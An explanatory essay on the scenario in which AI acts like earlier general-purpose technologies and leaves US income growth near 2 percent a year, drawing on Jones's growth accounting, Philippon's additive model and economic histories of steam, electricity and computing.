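# AI as just another general-purpose technology: the scenario in which long-run growth does not change

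## What the scenario says and the growth economics it rests on

Economists disagree about how artificial intelligence will affect long-run economic growth. In one scenario, AI is a very large innovation of a familiar kind. It spreads through the economy over several decades, changes how most people work and makes them richer, while income per person keeps growing at about 2 percent a year, roughly its pace in the United States since 1870. Charles I. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, calls this scenario "business as usual". It is also a stagnation scenario in the narrow sense that the growth rate stays the same, although income continues to rise.

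An early statement of the scenario is a short passage in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023), a paper for the annual Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2023. The passage comes at the end of a list of forces that might sustain growth. Jones pointed out that steam engines, electricity, internal combustion engines, tractors and semiconductors had each automated part of the economy, but none had accelerated growth in the past 150 years. Perhaps AI would do no more than "postpone a slowdown for several more decades". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the Summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) made the idea half of a larger argument, comparing business as usual with a scenario in which AI accelerates growth drastically.

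In that explosive-growth scenario, AI first automates software engineering. The automated programmers then improve AI until it can do anything a person can do on a computer. Companies run billions of copies, each perhaps a hundred times faster than a human worker, to develop better chips, medicines and robots. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called this a "country of geniuses in a data center". Once good robots exist, machines can do physical tasks too. In growth economists' models, an economy where machines can perform every task grows far faster than any on record. In the podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Jones saw no reason why this could not happen within 25 years, though he was unsure about three or five.

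Jones sets out the business-as-usual scenario but does not forecast it. He told the interviewer that he thinks of the scenarios as "two extremes", and survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), a blog write-up of one of his talks, reports that he called both caricatures and placed the actual future somewhere in between. If anything, he leans towards acceleration. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) described an unchanged 2 percent line as "the worst case scenario" and said that the argument for faster growth persuaded him, over 25 years if not over five. In the podcast interview that McDowell wrote up, he said that extending the straight line for another 30 years had been a very good guide in the past, but that he no longer thought it was. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, quotes the essay's warning that its perspective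 is "inherently speculative". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on the same history with more conviction, stressing that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year, through the mechanisation of farming, steam, electricity, computers and the internet.

### Income, technology and ideas

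Income per person here means gross domestic product (the value of everything an economy produces in a year) divided by population and adjusted for inflation. Because growth compounds, income that grows at *g* percent a year doubles in about 70/*g* years, or 35 years at 2 percent and 70 years at 1 percent. Economists usually plot income per person on a ratio scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. On this scale, steady percentage growth is a straight line.

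The debate depends on the distinction between level effects and growth effects, which the same chart can illustrate. An invention has a level effect if it makes income permanently higher but leaves later growth as it was, so the line moves up and continues parallel to its old course. It has a growth effect if it permanently raises the growth rate, which makes the line steeper. The light bulb is a standard example of a level effect. It raised productivity growth while households and factories were adopting it, and the extra growth stopped once everyone had electric light.

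A general-purpose technology can sustain the extra growth for much longer because industries across the economy adopt it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions where it is used. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with better bread ovens, which help only bakers. The extra growth still need not last forever, and the stagnation scenario treats each general-purpose technology as a level effect that takes decades to work through.

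Economists track technology with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Robert Solow made the first estimate in the 1950s. Freethink's *It’s far too early to call “peak ideas”* reports that output per worker more than doubled between 1909 and 1949 while capital per worker rose only about 30 percent, and TFP almost doubled. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes gains from better management and a better match of people to jobs.

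The theory starts from an insight that later won Paul Romer a Nobel prize, which is that ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. Most goods are rival, meaning one person's use prevents anyone else's. Equipping a million workers with computers therefore takes a million computers, but a single vaccine design can protect billions of people. As a result, living standards depend on the total number of ideas people have ever had, not the number per person. Ideas come from people who search for them, so in the long run income per person grows only if the number of searchers keeps growing. Because the share of the population doing research cannot rise without limit, population growth ultimately determines how fast income per person can grow.

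The theory implies that growth will eventually fall below 2 percent a year unless something happens to sustain it. Jones used growth accounting to split US growth since the 1950s into its sources, and found that 0.5 of the 2 percentage points came from more schooling, 0.2 from a larger share of people in work and 1.3 from TFP. Of the TFP part, he attributed 0.7 points to a rising share of resources going into research, 0.3 to a better allocation of talent and 0.3 to population growth. He warns that the sizes are uncertain. But every source except population growth has to level off at some point. Americans in the labour force gained almost a year of education per decade during the twentieth century, and recent cohorts have gained far less. That leaves growth of about 0.3 percent a year, or less if populations shrink. "Business as usual" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a scenario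 in which growth stays at 2 percent.

AI could be one more great discovery, like electricity, with many applications for people to work out. It could also do some of the searching for new ideas itself, so that the number of searchers would no longer depend on the number of people. Jones, with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, showed in 2019 that growth rates can rise in such a model. The stagnation scenario allows for some automated research. In the 2026 essay, Jones observes that many earlier technologies also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific tools, and that "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate". The journal's managing editor reproduces the passage in a Conversable Economist blog post, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

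### The argument step by step

1. *US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through several technologies that transformed the economy.* This is an observation. National income statistics bear on the growth rate, and economic histories bear on how transformative the technologies were.

2. *Within each field, ideas get harder to find.* Researchers have observed this in particular fields by comparing effort with results. Extending it to every field is an inference. In a set of slides on AI and growth, Jones (2025) writes growth as research productivity (the growth obtained per unit of research effort) multiplied by research effort, with the first falling and the second rising. He compares the result to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll, who has to run to stay in the same place.

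3. *Without new technologies, growth would therefore have slowed.* This is an inference about a counterfactual growth path, meaning the growth that would have occurred without a given technology. Nobody can observe such a path. Histories can show whether older technologies were running out of improvements, and growth models can show whether the story hangs together.

4. *AI may be the next technology of this kind.* This is an analogy. It weakens if AI can carry out research without people, so tests of AI as a researcher matter here, as do models in which the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest.

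5. *Growth therefore stays near 2 percent.* This is a forecast, and productivity statistics will in time confirm or refute it.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that growth would have slowed without new technologies such as electricity and the transistor. In the transcript from McDowell, Jones called this "a hypothesis", not yet a settled view, and said its merit was that it made sense of the data. It would explain why the income chart has no bend even though electricity changed almost everything about work and daily life. But the chart alone cannot establish the claim. Jones's growth accounting gives a partly different explanation for the same straight line, which is that schooling and research kept increasing, and income data cannot show how far growth would have dropped if that research had not produced electricity or the transistor.

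The forecast of 2 percent growth also depends on AI adding about as much to growth as the exhaustion of older technologies takes away, which the earlier steps do not establish. New technologies have roughly offset such losses for a century and a half, which is some reason to expect AI to do the same, but nothing in the argument as it stands requires it to.

### How much AI could matter with growth unchanged

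Suppose that income per person grows at its historical rate of 2 percent a year for the next 50 years, and that without AI growth would have slipped to 1 percent. Income ends up about 2.69 times as high as today (1.02^50), instead of about 1.64 times (1.01^50). AI has therefore made people about 64 percent richer than they would have been without it, even though growth never rose above its historical rate.

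In his San Francisco talk, Jones puts US income per person at around $90,000. Fifty years of growth at 2 percent would raise that to about $242,000 in today's prices, and 50 years at 1 percent to about $148,000. The gap, about $94,000 a year, is slightly more than income per person today. AI would account for half of all growth over the period, but a chart of income would still show the same straight line as before.

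The answer depends heavily on how the economy would grow without AI, which nobody can measure. The table repeats the calculation for a milder slowdown and for the 0.3 percent growth that remains in Jones's accounting once its temporary sources have run out.

| Annual growth without AI | Income after 50 years without AI (today = 1) | Gain from AI if growth is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 2.1 | 28 percent |
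| 1 percent | 1.6 | 64 percent |
| 0.3 percent | 1.2 | 132 percent |

If growth would have stayed at 2 percent anyway, the gain is zero. An unbroken trend in 2075 will not, alone, show which row of the table applies.

### Claims that people confuse with it

AI could be very useful without changing long-run growth. Jones opens the essay by calling AI probably the "most transformative technology of the modern era", and he compares it with computing. A computer today has roughly 100 million times as many transistors as one from the early 1970s. In the podcast transcript that accompanies the article by McDowell, Jones guessed that this had made him perhaps only twice as productive, because he still has to decide which data to use and which theory to test. Conversable Economist suggests that a forecaster in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted an unrecognisable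 economy. Income statistics also leave out much of what people value. If AI research gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, few would call it a disappointment just because growth stayed at 2 percent.

The stagnation scenario can also be confused with a delay in growth. New technologies take a long time to show up in productivity figures, since firms must first redesign their processes and retrain their staff. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson for the argument that a general-purpose technology may at first look weak in the statistics for this reason. Jones agrees that diffusion takes decades, but in the San Francisco talk he presents slow diffusion and the unchanged growth rate as separate lessons from history. Someone who believes only in delay expects growth to pick up once firms have reorganised, whereas in the stagnation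 scenario it never rises above its old trend. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are compatible with either view, as is Conversable Economist's prediction that AI's effect on growth will be modest "for a decade or two".

Growth does not fall in this scenario either, though some economists expect it to. In discussing why major improvements may now be harder to find, Kishtainy mentions Robert Gordon, who stresses how much innovations such as electric lighting and running water did for the twentieth century. Jones also gives reasons to expect a slowdown, and growth had already slowed somewhat before the current AI systems arrived. TFP growth in US private business averaged 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022. In manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, it dropped from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. A pessimist like Gordon and a believer in the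 stagnation scenario can both accept these figures. They disagree about whether AI is a big enough discovery to offset the slowdown.

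## The record of 150 years of growth near 2 percent

On a ratio scale, US income per person since about 1870 lies close to a straight line that rises 2 percent a year. Jones builds this series by joining the government's national income accounts, which go back only to 1929, to estimates for earlier years by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa.

Growth has differed from 2 percent for decades at a time. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts U.S. growth at 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. The postwar figure combines 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s with 1.74 percent after 1970. Between 1929 and 1950, income fell far below its trend and then rose above it, during the Depression and the Second World War. Over 50 years, growth of 1.95 percent instead of 1.75 percent makes people about 10 percent richer.

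Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, illustrates how steady growth has been by imagining an economist in 1929 who fits a trend to US income since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards.

Productivity growth has been slower since 2003. TFP in private business grew only 0.6 percent a year up to 2022, and Jones finds essentially no growth in manufacturing TFP after 2005. Some economists suspect that the statistics miss the value of free online services, but Jones replies that the slowdown was more severe in manufacturing, which statisticians measure best. The latest figures are somewhat higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that TFP in private nonfarm business grew 1.5 percent in 2024, and its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives 0.8 percent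 for 2025. Two years are too few to establish a new trend, and the bureau's series excludes farms, while Jones's includes them.

### Causes that changed while growth did not

The 1995 paper used the steadiness of US growth to test the "endogenous growth" models of the 1980s and early 1990s, in which a lasting change in policy or research effort permanently changes the growth rate. Economists had proposed at least ten causes of such permanent changes, including investment, schooling, openness to trade and secure property rights. Jones reasoned that if one of these permanently affects growth and has risen a great deal, growth should have risen too, unless something else offset the increase.

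Several of the proposed causes of growth had risen a great deal. US spending on machinery and other durable equipment went from 4.4 percent of GDP in the early 1950s to 7.2 percent in the late 1980s. The average adult over 25 had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million. In the leading models, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so it should have risen about fivefold, but total factor productivity growth showed no upward trend in the United States, France, Germany or Japan. Jones also estimated that a rise in investment lifts growth for eight to ten years at most.

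Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had had a large and lasting effect on US growth, or the effects had "miraculously" cancelled out. The second possibility resembles the stagnation scenario, in which new technologies offset the exhaustion of old ones. Jones explained the cancellation by assuming that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so more research uses up the easier ideas sooner. This explains why more researchers did not mean faster growth, but not why a new general-purpose technology should arrive each time the last one fades.

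The test is also less precise than the straight line makes it look, because growth varies so much from year to year. Average growth in 1950–1987 was within a tenth of a percentage point of the 1880–1929 average, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points. This comparison alone cannot rule out that the underlying growth rate nearly doubled. It is still strong evidence against the models in which growth is proportional to research, because a fivefold rise in research would have meant growth of around 9 percent.

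### Where the 2 percent came from

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) presents the growth accounting in which population growth is the only lasting source of growth. The table shows how Jones estimated each source and what limits it.

| Source | Points of growth a year | Basis for the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Almost one extra year per decade, each worth 5 to 7 percent in earnings | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
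| More people in work | 0.2 | Share of population employed rose from 55 to 62 percent, as women took jobs | The share cannot pass 100 percent |
| Rising research intensity | 0.7 | The remainder after the other sources | The share of workers in research cannot pass 100 percent |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Less discrimination against women and Black Americans, 1960–2010 | The gains end once talent is in the right jobs |
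| Population growth | 0.3 | Labour force growth of 1 percent a year, times an assumed one-third | Lasts only while the population grows |

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Good data exist on schooling and employment. For the allocation of talent, he "pencils in" a number from one study. He acknowledges another study that found allocation in manufacturing getting worse, though measurement error may explain most of that finding.

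Jones attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas. He divides it between research intensity and population growth by assuming that 1 percent more researchers eventually raises income by a third of a percent. If the true figure were half a percent, each would account for 0.5 points. Official statistics also probably undercount research, since they mostly leave out the work of starting new firms, and nobody knows how much foreign research to include.

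Steady growth in the past does not imply steady growth in the future, because of the limits in the table. Schooling is close to its limit. About 85 percent of young Americans finish high school and a third finish a four-year college, and neither share has changed much since the 1990s. Research is still expanding, but more slowly. The number of US researchers grew 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Population growth is falling almost everywhere, and women in high-income countries now have about 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration.

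Growth could take a long time to fall to the 0.3 percent a year that population growth supports. Fewer than 10 million people in the world do research full time, or one or two in every thousand, so the number could rise a lot. Jones estimates that if economic development in countries such as China and India multiplied the number of researchers by three to seven, the increase could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth for a century. Removing the barriers that keep American women from becoming inventors could add as much as 0.3 points. Even if both gains were as large as these estimates allow, and population grew at its old pace, the total would be only about 1 percent a year.

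The speed of the decline is also uncertain. Suppose TFP is growing 2 percent a year, its long-run rate is 1 percent, and the share of people in research stops rising. In Jones's simplest model, TFP growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate if ideas get harder to find as fast as they seem to in the US economy as a whole. It takes about 200 years if ideas get harder to find at the much slower rate that he and his co-authors estimated for computer chips.

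In the stagnation scenario, AI therefore has to offset a decline in growth from other sources, and that decline gets larger over time. Replacing the contribution of schooling alone takes half a point a year, and replacing every temporary source would eventually take 1.7 points. The weak TFP figures since 2003 add to the problem. Slower gains in schooling cannot explain them, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics already adjusts them for the education and experience of the workforce.

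### A short record from one country

The record contains few technologies comparable to AI. Jones lists five, from the steam engine to the semiconductor, and that count is generous because it separates tractors from the internal combustion engines that power them. If none of those five sped up growth, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate odds from a few trials, gives a 1 in 7 chance that the next technology will. With only three earlier technologies, the chance is 1 in 5. Applying the rule also assumes that AI is the same kind of technology as the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

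The 1995 test also covers causes other than technology. Investment, schooling and research all rose without a lasting effect on growth, so the case does not depend entirely on five inventions. But most of this evidence comes from one country in one century.

Jones ran the same tests on 14 other advanced economies and found that six had grown significantly faster after the Second World War than in 1900–1929: Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. In several countries growth then declined. Jones attributes most of this pattern to rebuilding, since the war had badly damaged all of the six except Australia, and new machines and buildings raise output quickly where few are left. Countries behind the leader can also grow fast by adopting existing technology. These are reasonable grounds for using US data, but they leave a sample of one. Including more countries would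 not add many independent cases, because ideas spread between them.

### Growth over the very long run

A chart that begins in 1870 also leaves out the largest change in growth on record. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, notes that British income per person hardly grew until the 1600s. Growth of 2 percent a year therefore resulted from an earlier acceleration, mainly the Industrial Revolution.

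Defenders of explosive growth think this acceleration could resume. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year. They explain the past acceleration with a feedback loop. For most of history, better technology let the world feed more people, who came up with more ideas, which improved technology further. The loop broke around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children even as incomes rose. AI could restore the loop if it can do people's jobs, because an economy could then use its extra output to build more AI workers.

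On this account, the straight line since 1870 comes from an economy in which higher output no longer led to more people and so to more ideas. Electricity and computers did not restore that link, so their failure to speed up growth is little evidence about a technology that could restore it. This is a good reason not to treat the record as a forecast.

But the argument applies only if AI can substitute for people across most of the economy, including research, and we cannot tell from the history of growth whether it will. The evidence of a smooth acceleration is also weak. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a debate over how reliable economic data from the distant past are and how well models of gradual acceleration fit them. If growth instead jumped once, with the Industrial Revolution, there is only one precedent for a jump. And when technology limited population, much of the growth in world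 output reflected population growth, with little change in income per person. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon, an economist at New York University, questions whether growth was ever exponential. Economists usually assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage each year, but he argues that it grows by a constant amount. If TFP is *A* today, the usual forecast for *t* years ahead is *A*(1 + *g*)^*t*, where *g* is the growth rate, while his is *A* + *bt*, where *b* is the fixed yearly increment.

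He fitted both formulas to US data for 1947–1983 and used them to forecast 1984–2019. The constant-percentage formula's forecasts were far too high, while the constant-amount formula's were close. TFP rose each year by about 2.45 percent of its 1947 level. That is growth of 2.45 percent at first, half that after about 40 years, when TFP has doubled, and 1 percent after 60. On this view, the recent slowdown in US productivity growth was to be expected. In data for 23 countries, the usual constant-percentage formula's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than his.

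A follow-up paper with data to 2022 reached the same result by a different method. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) initially put 90 percent of the weight on constant percentages, then updated it with each year of US data. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board.) The data up to 1960 were not enough to distinguish the two models, but by the end the weight on constant amounts was close to 100 percent. Constant amounts also gave smaller forecast errors in 22 of the 23 countries. The paper's text names Ireland as the exception, but its table of errors shows Greece as the exception.

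Income per person can look exponential even if TFP grows in a straight line, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines and buildings, which raise income further. Income then rises by larger and larger amounts, although its percentage growth still declines. Philippon shows that a quadratic curve fits US income per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential one. The exponential curve ends up about $8,000 off, or 13 percent of actual income, but a gap of that size is hard to see on a ratio scale. A good fit to the 2 percent line is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay at 2 percent.

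A constant yearly increase in TFP cannot describe all of history, so Philippon adds occasional breaks at which the increase jumps. He finds two breaks in Britain, one between 1650 and 1700 and one around 1830, and one in the United States around 1930. He links the US break to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the US increase went from 0.017 to 0.057 a year. He suggests a model in which each year has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of a new break.

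In *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, published by The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but Philippon's model incomplete. Growth has sped up over the very long run, so breaks should have become larger and more frequent, but in the model they arrive at random with constant odds. The model also does not predict how large a break will be, and Crawford asks why computers have not produced one.

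The result also depends partly on what counts as technology. Philippon's preferred measure of TFP includes the effect of better education. When he excludes education, the yearly increments shrink slightly over time, though the decline is not statistically significant. He warns that growth could be lower than his model implies if the twentieth century's gains in schooling do not happen again. The model also does not remove the problem of ideas getting harder to find. The number of US researchers rose fivefold while the yearly increment stayed the same, so the average researcher added less even by this measure.

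Philippon's findings partly support the stagnation scenario and partly weaken it. If he is right about 1930, a general-purpose technology did raise TFP growth, from about 1 percent a year to about 3.3 percent. The acceleration then faded, as one would expect of a level effect that takes decades to complete. He forecasts that, with a constant population, US output in 2060 would be 1.59 times its 2020 level, which is growth of about 1.2 percent a year. From that baseline, AI would have to cause another break just to bring growth back to its old rate of about 2 percent.

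### The path without electricity

The additive model also estimates what would have happened without the break of the 1930s. If TFP had kept rising by 0.017 a year until 2019, it would have reached about 3.2 times its 1890 level, instead of about 8 times, and its growth would have slowed to 0.5 percent a year. The stagnation scenario depends on a counterfactual path like this one. But the path is an extrapolation, and the data cannot show that TFP would have followed it. Someone who assumes a constant percentage growth rate could extrapolate from the same years and conclude that growth would have continued much as before.

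Philippon asks what would have happened if the boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. The answer depends heavily on whether TFP grows by constant percentages or constant amounts. With constant percentages, TFP today would be 58 percent higher and output per hour would be twice as high. With constant amounts, TFP would be about 10 percent higher and GDP about 15 percent higher. Philippon finds the first result implausible, and his forecasting tests favour the second model. However, those tests compare the models only on actual history, in which the boom came in the 1930s.

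## Economic histories of steam, electricity and computing

Economic historians have estimated how much steam, electricity and computing each added to productivity growth. If growth has stayed near 2 percent because new technologies replaced old ones as its source, each should have made a sizeable contribution, and growth should have slowed whenever one technology's contribution faded before the next could make up for it.

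Most of the estimates apply growth accounting to a single technology. A new machine can raise labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour, in three ways. Businesses give each worker more machines, which economists call capital deepening. The machines also get cheaper as their makers become more efficient. Finally, users may learn better ways of working, and economists call the resulting gains spillovers when they go beyond what the machines earn for their owners.

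Nicholas Crafts applied the method to Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year, and income from steam engines was about 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two shows that capital deepening added 0.09 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.05 points. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew slightly faster, at 4.3 percent a year, but income from engines was only 0.1 percent of national income, so capital deepening added just 0.004 points. A new technology adds little to growth at first, however fast it spreads, because it is a small part of the economy.

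The table shows the contributions of all three technologies, compiled by Crafts and Woltjer (2021) in *Growth accounting in economic history*, next to labour productivity growth in the same country. The growth rates since 1995 come from an August 2026 essay by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The years in the two columns do not always match, and the growth rates come from several data sets.

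| Technology | Period | Contribution (points a year) | Labour productivity growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1870 | 0.30 | 1.1 (1830–1860) |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 0.8 (1890–1913) |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers | 2.4 |
| Electricity, US | 1929–1941 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
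| Computing, US | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 1.5 (1973–1989) |
| Computing, US | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | nearly 3.0 |
| Computing, US | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 1.5 (2010s) |

### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. At that time, steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used virtually none.

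Early engines burned too much coal to compete with water power in many places. To produce the same power, Newcomen engines, which preceded Watt's, needed 30 pounds of coal, Watt's needed 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and those of the early twentieth century needed 2. High pressure required better boilers, and textile mills could not use it economically until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870.

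Steam also required people to reorganise. Kishtainy points to the move of workers into factories. Railways, which at first ran entirely on steam, needed a network of track. The first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 percent of GDP. In Crafts's 2003 estimates, railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1850 and 1870, about twice as much as stationary engines. Together they added 0.38 points a year, which was steam's largest contribution in any period and came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

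British growth rose as steam spread, and it stayed higher. Labour productivity grew 0.3 percent a year in 1800–1830 and 1.1 percent in 1830–1860, and it was still growing 0.8 percent a year around 1900. But steam accounts for only about a third of the increase after 1830, and its effect before then was tiny. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) cites G. N. von Tunzelmann's calculation that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. Unlike growth accounting, this calculation allows for what people would have used instead.

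Late Victorian Britain offers a rare test of whether growth slows between two technologies. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5 percent a year in 1831–1871 to 0.8 percent in 1871–1911. In 1952, Phelps-Brown and Handfield-Jones proposed that growth slowed because the great expansion of steam power was over and electricity had not yet taken its place. Crafts rejects this explanation. Capital deepening from steam added 0.11 percentage points a year to industrial productivity growth in 1830–1870 and 0.20 points in 1870–1910, so it contributed more during the slowdown than before it. TFP growth from steam did weaken, but only by around 0.1 points.

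This episode therefore gives the stagnation scenario little support, but it does not refute it, because steam had not run out of uses by 1910. Estimates differ on whether steam's contribution had started to fall. In the 2003 paper it fell to 0.21 points after 1870, whereas Crafts and Woltjer's later figure for 1870–1910 is as high as the one for the previous 40 years.

### Electricity in American factories

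American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam in manufacturing only around 1920, and the switch was not complete until the 1940s, according to *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart's (2026) statement to a US Senate committee. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared this slow transition with the spread of computers to help economists understand why so much new technology was producing so little measured productivity growth.

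The delay was largely due to the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had a large central engine that drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the layout of the building had to suit the engine. Electricity allowed each machine to have its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then place machines where the work required them, move materials between them more easily, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But to get these savings, owners had to redesign factories that still worked. Rinehart quotes David's description of the change as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", which gathered real momentum in the United States only after 1914–17.

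TFP growth in manufacturing then rose from 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919 to 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s, according to older estimates by the economist John Kendrick that Crafts used in 2001. David and Gavin Wright compared industries and found that TFP growth had sped up more in those that adopted unit drive more widely. From the size of this relationship, they estimated that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth. Using this result, Crafts estimated that electricity contributed a total of 0.98 points a year to growth in output per person in the 1920s, almost half of that growth.

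Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, repeated the comparison with more industries and better data on workers' skills, and reduced that estimate by more than half. They found that electricity, including spillovers, accounted for 0.23 of the 1.63 percentage points of annual TFP growth in the 1920s, and that electric motors had no significant spillovers in the 1930s. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because economists have no agreed method for measuring spillovers, and the industries that installed the most motors may also have been modernising in other ways.

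US labour productivity growth rose in the 1920s and kept rising long after electricity's peak. It averaged 1.9 percent a year in 1899–1919, 2.4 percent in the 1920s, 2.5 percent in 1929–1941 and 3.3 percent in 1948–1973, before falling to 1.5 percent in 1973–1989. These swings are larger than those in income per person, partly because working hours also changed.

With spillovers included, electricity explains about half of the increase in productivity growth in the 1920s. It cannot explain much of the further increase after 1929, because its contribution fell. There is also no sign in the figures that growth would have slowed without electricity. If its contribution is subtracted from both periods, growth still rises slightly, from about 1.8 percent a year before 1919 to 2.0 percent in the 1920s.

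### Computing

Microchips date from 1959, and by the 1980s computers were common in American businesses. Companies had to reorganise their administrative work to make good use of them. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts thinks economists had expected too much too soon. Computing and communications equipment was already adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, more than steam ever added in Britain.

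Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much of the growth came from computing. In the figures that Crafts took from their work, labour productivity grew 1.54 percent a year in 1991–1995 and 2.43 percent a year in 1996–2001. Computing's contribution rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points between the two periods, enough to explain the entire acceleration. About 1 point of the later figure came from businesses using more computing equipment, and the rest came from TFP growth in the industries that made it.

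The boom lasted about a decade. Computing contributed only 0.64 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 2004–2012, less than before 1995, and that growth was back at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. Of the three technologies, computing best fits a level effect, because growth rose while businesses were investing heavily in computers and then returned to its earlier rate.

Computing also provides the best evidence that growth would have been slower without a new general-purpose technology. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, everything except computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1974–1990, 0.67 in 1991–1995 and 0.64 in 1996–2001. Without computing or a substitute, productivity would have grown less than half as fast from 1974 to 2001.

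But without computers, businesses would probably have spent some of that money on other machines, and chip designers would have worked on other products. So 0.7 percent is probably too low an estimate of growth without computers. Crafts warns that growth accounting leaves open the "much harder" question of how much faster productivity grew because of a technology. The answer depends on how much other investment the technology displaced and how much it encouraged.

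Computing also did not prevent a large slowdown after 1973, when labour productivity growth fell to less than half its earlier rate. Its contribution was already substantial, but for two decades it offset only part of the decline in older sources of growth. The boom after 1995 brought growth close to its postwar rate, but only temporarily.

Differences in measurement make computing's contribution look somewhat larger relative to those of steam and electricity. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements, so a machine that costs the same but works twice as fast counts as more capital. The estimates for steam and electricity in the table do not include this adjustment. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raises computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year. This is not enough to change the ranking in the table, but it would bring computing before 1995 closer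 to electricity in the 1920s.

### Gordon's exceptional century

The economist Robert Gordon argues that the inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were exceptional, and that the growth they brought is unlikely to return. According to Bakker and colleagues, he sees productivity growth between 1891 and 1972 as "one big wave" that came from four groups of inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and communication and entertainment. He estimates that US TFP grew 0.46 percent a year in 1890–1920, 1.89 percent in 1920–1970 and 0.64 percent in 1970–2014.

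This conflicts with the view that successive technologies are equally important. If Gordon is right, computing replaced only a small part of the growth that earlier inventions had provided. An AI boom the size of the computing boom would then raise growth for a decade, after which it would be low again. AI would have to match several great inventions combined to restore mid-twentieth-century growth for a long period.

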